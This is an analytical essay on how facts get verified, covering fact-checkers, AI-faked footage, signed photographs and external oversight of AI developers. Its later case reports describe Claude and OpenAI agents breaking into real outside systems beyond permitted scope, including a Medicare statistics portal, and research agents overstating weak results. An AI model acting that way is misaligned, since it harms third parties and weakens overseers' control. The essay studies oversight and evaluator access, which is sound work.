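Community Notes on X doesn't fully replace fact-checkers, partly because its writers depend on them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein et al., 2025) found that notes cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. Fact-checkers in turn depend on archives to recover deleted posts and on official statistics to check politicians' numbers. Damage to either would therefore weaken many checks that seem independent of each other.

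Some organisations that call themselves fact-checkers work for governments. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes a Russian state-sponsored fact-checking network, and fact-checkers linked to the Iranian regime who pointed to AI-altered pictures of protests as evidence that the protests were staged. Asmolov also warns that such groups may combine with national AI models trained on censored text. A citizen who checked the state's chatbot against the state's fact-checker could then find that they agree, even though neither is independent of the state. Asmolov would rather have AI lay out competing interpretations than rule on what is true. That suits questions of blame or motive, but it would work poorly for questions such as whether a hospital was hit, where one side is wrong.

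### Footage that matches a real place

Open-source investigators work out what happened from public material, such as videos, maps and satellite pictures. A standard method is to match the buildings and shadows in a video to a real street and time of day. This used to be good evidence that the video was genuine, because faking a recognisable street convincingly took a lot of work. AI can now add an explosion to real footage of the street.

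Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, describes an unresolved case. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran. Some investigators declared it genuine after matching the buildings, and one found the coordinates of both blasts. AI-detection specialists then noticed blurred patches and saw that the explosion moved motorcycles unnaturally. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened or that civilians had died. The investigators had confirmed the event and its location, but this didn't establish whether the video was a real recording of the strike.

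The same article reports tests in which chatbots did poorly at verifying images and video. ChatGPT suggested two border crossings as the location of a video of the Gaza border, but failed to detect that the video was AI-generated. Gemini correctly identified Kyiv as the location of a missile strike in a photograph when the question was neutral, but answered Los Angeles when the user suggested it. These tests date from late 2025, so current models may do better. Gemini's error is more worrying for verification, because people usually check a picture after somebody has told them what it shows.

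Investigators still have methods that are harder to defeat with AI than a single match. They can find several recordings of one event from different phones and compare small details, such as the order in which windows break. They can also ask the person who filmed the event for the original file, and send someone to look at the damage. All of these methods take longer and need people near the scene, who are often the investigators with the least money.

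### Proving that a photograph is real

Detection software can't prove that a photograph is genuine. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a fake photograph of US Senator Mitch McConnell on life support, which spread in July 2026. Software identified it by an invisible watermark that some AI generators add. Days later McConnell's office released a real photograph to end the speculation, but none of the tools could establish that it was genuine. Some found no sign of AI and others gave a low probability of it, so anyone who preferred not to believe the photograph could still doubt it.

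Detectors also raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures are fake, and that a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 59 pictures, about 50 of them genuine.

Signed camera metadata takes the opposite approach and provides evidence that a picture is genuine. A camera that follows the C2PA standard calculates a fingerprint of each picture, then uses a secret key stored in the camera to sign the fingerprint and details such as the time. Anyone can confirm that the picture hasn't changed since it was signed. But the signature is reliable only if the camera works properly. In September 2025 Nikon cancelled its signing certificates after a photographer showed that one of its models would sign a picture it hadn't taken. Even a camera that worked perfectly would sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake.

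Social media platforms usually strip out this signed history, if publishing software hasn't already done so. Some photographers are relieved by this. Schellmann and colleagues warn that the history can reveal where a reporter or an anonymous source was, and that authoritarian governments could use it to track people. Even without the location, camera details could link a picture of soldiers beating a protester to a harmless one on the photographer's public profile.

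News organisations give some photographers in hostile places cameras that don't sign their pictures, because signing can put the photographers in danger. If the public learns to distrust unsigned pictures, it will distrust these first, and the governments that made signing dangerous will benefit. A newsroom could reduce the problem by checking the camera's signature privately, then publishing the picture under its own signature. Readers would have to trust the newsroom, as they did before, but the photographer's details would stay out of the published file. If a photographer can't safely carry a signing camera at all, the best available check is still an editor who knows them.

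### Where AI makes checking cheaper

There is a good case that AI does these sources more good than harm. It can read archives and official records that nobody had the staff to read, so records that were available only in theory become usable.

In December 2023, the *New York Times* investigated whether Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in parts of southern Gaza that it had told civilians were safe. Its reporters trained an AI tool to search satellite images for craters, then examined the results themselves and discarded the mistakes. They identified 208 craters consistent with such bombs. Searching the whole area by eye would have taken far longer, and Israel hadn't published a list. The total is a minimum because the reporters couldn't count craters the tool had missed.

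AI has also helped repair Wikipedia. *Improving Wikipedia verifiability with AI* (Petroni et al., 2023) describes a system that finds citations that don't support the sentence they follow and suggests better ones. For the 10% of citations it rated worst, people preferred its suggestion to the existing source 70% of the time. Accepting every suggestion would make some articles worse, but an editor who read both sources could fix many more citations in an evening than before. At the BLS, software has for years assigned most of the standard codes to written descriptions of workplace injuries, which gives staff more time for the difficult cases.

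In all three examples, AI has made existing records easier to use, but it hasn't done as much to produce new ones. No model can recover the unemployment rate for October 2025, or save a news article that a publisher wouldn't let anyone copy. As with local news, AI may weaken the incentive to produce records by drawing visitors away from the source. Payment can offset some of this. Several AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, now pay the Wikimedia Foundation for fast access to its articles, although money alone won't bring in new volunteers.

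The best use of the money AI saves would be collecting records. If software lets a statistical office code survey answers with half the staff, the office could send the other half to interview people at home. Instead, budget cuts have tended to take away the savings and reduce the number of interviewers.

### How the sources compare

Of these sources, only Britain's labour survey has a documented rebuilding schedule. The other rebuilding times below are rough estimates, and none covers records that were never made.

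| Source | What it alone can establish | What relies on it | How AI already reaches into it | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official surveys | How many people are out of work and looking for it | Opinion polls, interest-rate decisions, fact-checks | AI agents can fill in online questionnaires, and software codes some answers | At least four years in Britain |
| Web archives | What a page displayed on a given date | Reporters, courts, Wikipedia citations | Publishers block crawlers to keep articles from AI companies | Months to resume copying, but unsaved pages are gone |
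| Wikipedia | How an article reached its present wording, and who objected | Readers, search engines, AI training | Chatbots take some of its readers and write some of its articles | Ten years or more, if its editors left |
| Stack Overflow | What other programmers found when they tried a solution | Programmers, AI training | Chatbots now answer most such questions in private | It may never recover, though old answers survive |
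| Fact-checkers | What the people behind a viral claim say when someone asks them | Platforms, Community Notes, newsrooms | AI helps to find claims and also produces more false ones | One to three years for staff, longer for a reputation |
| Visual investigators | Whether separate recordings and physical damage fit the same event | Newsrooms, courts, human rights groups | AI can fake footage of real places and speeds up searches | Several years to train people with local knowledge |
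| Signed photographs | That a picture hasn't changed since a particular camera signed it | Newsrooms, and readers where the signature survives | AI editing tools can add their own entries to the history | Five to ten years to replace cameras and publishing software |

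## Case reports: who has caught errors by AI systems

Records in an archive or a statistical office help expose an AI system's error only if someone compares them with the system's output. In the best-documented cases from 2026, the people who caught errors were mostly specialists, and the records they needed often belonged to the company that made the system.

### Research agents and judges who knew the answer

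An AI agent works through a long task by itself, running programs and using websites. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do original research. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

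The agents had read widely, repaired broken computing setups and run hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data. But the experiments didn't support their conclusions. In one project, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called this "a huge leap". In the other project, David Africa noticed that the personality traits the agent had tested looked hand-picked.

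Several kinds of knowledge helped the judges see this. The agents' first ideas resembled the judges' own, so the judges knew how much work it took to test such ideas properly. They knew the earlier research, and Nguyen could name the papers that had already done most of what the agent presented. They also knew what a satisfactory answer looked like, because they had spent months writing one.

An ordinary referee has less information to work with. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

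The agents repeatedly sent drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It noticed many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish how accurate the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

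The human judges weren't neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. Expert judges will be hard to find in large numbers, since each must spend months working on the question and then days grading the answer.

These judges could reject the work. A manager who receives a similar paper from their company's agents will usually know less about the question and may have a reason to welcome the result.

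### A company's case for its own safety

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its Claude models could cause a catastrophe. Part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and includes Claude's review of the argument. That review may improve the argument, but Claude's errors could easily be correlated with those of the models under discussion.

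METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, supplied an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

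People who had read the internal version of Anthropic's report saw examples that were missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all of the public report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

The review had limits. It relied solely on the internal report, so METR's staff couldn't compare that report with the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but didn't change any of its conclusions. An unused veto still matters, because the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks.

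Criticism can still lead to a correction. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. METR had no power to order a revision, so its influence came from being able to publish its disagreement.

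### On what terms outsiders get in

Companies have since offered evaluators more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

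OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the pilot's terms.

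| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each evaluator |
| Staff and time | Six people, with a commitment to ongoing access | Six people for four months from Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
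| Openness about limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but used its right of redaction to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which is plausible, was that the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

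METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Much of the evidence readers would need to judge that for themselves is missing. Because METR had the right to describe the gaps, readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust.

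Apollo Research has used its similar right at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, which seems right based on the published terms.

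Wider access matters because many problems arise before a product exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model shortly before release can't catch failures that happen during development or inside the company.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even good access is enough. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that some of them have what METR calls "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it.

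Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, is harder to answer. Boeing's in-house representatives worked for a company with an interest in their silence, but the regulator backing them could refuse to certify an aircraft. Although METR's staff work for an outside organisation, no one backing them has agreed to halt a model's release at their request. A legal right of access would do more to fix this than further improving the voluntary terms.

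### Break-ins that came to light later

AI companies keep transcripts of what their agents do. Ordinary software logs the agent's commands and the replies from other computers as they happen, so those parts of a transcript can serve as a primary record. The model's own explanation of what it was doing isn't a primary record, because it comes from the model being checked.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of relevant files. Staff came across those files in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth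 incident, from January. METR's involvement therefore helped expose the search's omission before METR's evaluators had read the files.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a scan that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic designed this one after it knew about them. People could test the scan by reading a random sample of what each stage discarded.

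The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, caught a different case in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then standard in its tests but no longer is. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's analysis followed in October. Because the institute had run the tests, it could report what happened without waiting for Anthropic to search its files.

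Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, was in a much weaker position. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending broke into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, so tests of those models might not have revealed the danger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

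The agency learned of the breach from OpenAI 12 weeks later. OpenAI's security staff had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, but didn't email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where agency staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September. Anthony Albanese's complaint is in the headline of Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

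Agency staff examined the portal themselves and on 15 September confirmed OpenAI's claim that it was vulnerable. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and offered supporting evidence. Checking this independently is harder, because the agency would need its own logs from June. An organisation that keeps logs for only 60 days would have deleted them before the email arrived.

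The public has the timeline because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and a minister tabled them in parliament on 23 November. Parliament would find it much harder to get the internal files of a company in San Francisco. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting deadline could shorten the 29 days OpenAI took to write to the agency after documenting the breach, but not the time it took to discover the breach. To shorten that, the agency would need to detect intruders itself, or the law would have to require companies to search their agents' transcripts promptly.

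### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematicians can use Lean to check proofs without a company's permission or months of work on the same question. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs. Its kernel, a small program that contains no AI, accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first writes a precise statement: if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof then has to supply k and justify it. An AI system might offer k = m + n, with the steps

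a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

The kernel confirms that the first step only substitutes what the statement allows, and that the second matches a rule already proved, 2(x + y) = 2x + 2y. If the AI system had proposed k = m × n instead, it couldn't have justified the last step for all whole numbers, and the kernel would have rejected the proof however convincing the explanation was. A research proof may need an enormous number of steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way.

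The kernel checks each proof and discards the failures, so an unreliable source of proofs, such as an AI system that fails 99 times in 100, is still useful. Specialists can inspect the kernel because it is small. Programmers have also written separate checkers in other languages, so a fault in one is less likely to let a bad proof through.

People still have to check for missing steps and added assumptions. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word *sorry*, or assume a statement without proving it. A short command lists the assumptions a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on *sorry*.

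A harder job is checking that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who wanted to prove that a council never overspends might write

budget − spending ≥ 0

Lean would accept a proof of this for every budget and level of spending, and the proof would be correct, but the council could still be bankrupt. A statement can also be true because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, "every even prime number above 2 is purple" is true because there are no such numbers.

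A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, but understanding it may take an expert, since one line can depend on dozens of definitions. If the same AI system wrote the definitions, the statement and the proof, one misunderstanding could affect all three. A mathematician can guard against this by writing the statement before the AI system starts, or two people can each write a version and use Lean to check a proof that the versions are equivalent.

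A checker like this works in mathematics because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. Few other fields can have one. Whether an agent opened a patient's file depends on what happened on a server in June, which can't be deduced from definitions. Engineers can prove that software meets a written specification, but they can't prove that the specification covers everything its users need.

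AI's success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how far people can trust it elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar divide within AI research. Agents have beaten human experts on some tasks that a program can score, but they failed on both projects that required judging what evidence would answer the question.

### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

All these cases became known because somebody looked for them. A company that never searched its transcripts would have fewer incidents to report than OpenAI or Anthropic, so incident counts are a bad way to rank companies. The cases also can't show who catches most AI errors, because evaluators and security teams publish what they find, while a clerk who corrects a wrong figure usually doesn't report it.

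Ecologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake without catching them all, and evaluators could use it on incidents. Two teams search the same transcripts without conferring, and then compare their lists:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose a company finds 20 incidents and an evaluator finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The evaluator found half of the company's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 30. The two teams found 25 different incidents between them, so about five remain undiscovered.

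This estimate works only if the teams' blind spots are unrelated. If both search with similar AI models, they will tend to find the same obvious incidents and miss the same obscure ones. With 14 incidents on both lists instead of 10, the estimated total would be about 21, the same number the teams had already found, so the search would look complete.

For the estimate to be useful, a company would have to give the evaluator its raw transcripts before revealing what its own search had found. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough for that. OpenAI would first have to agree to include this in the evaluator's scope.
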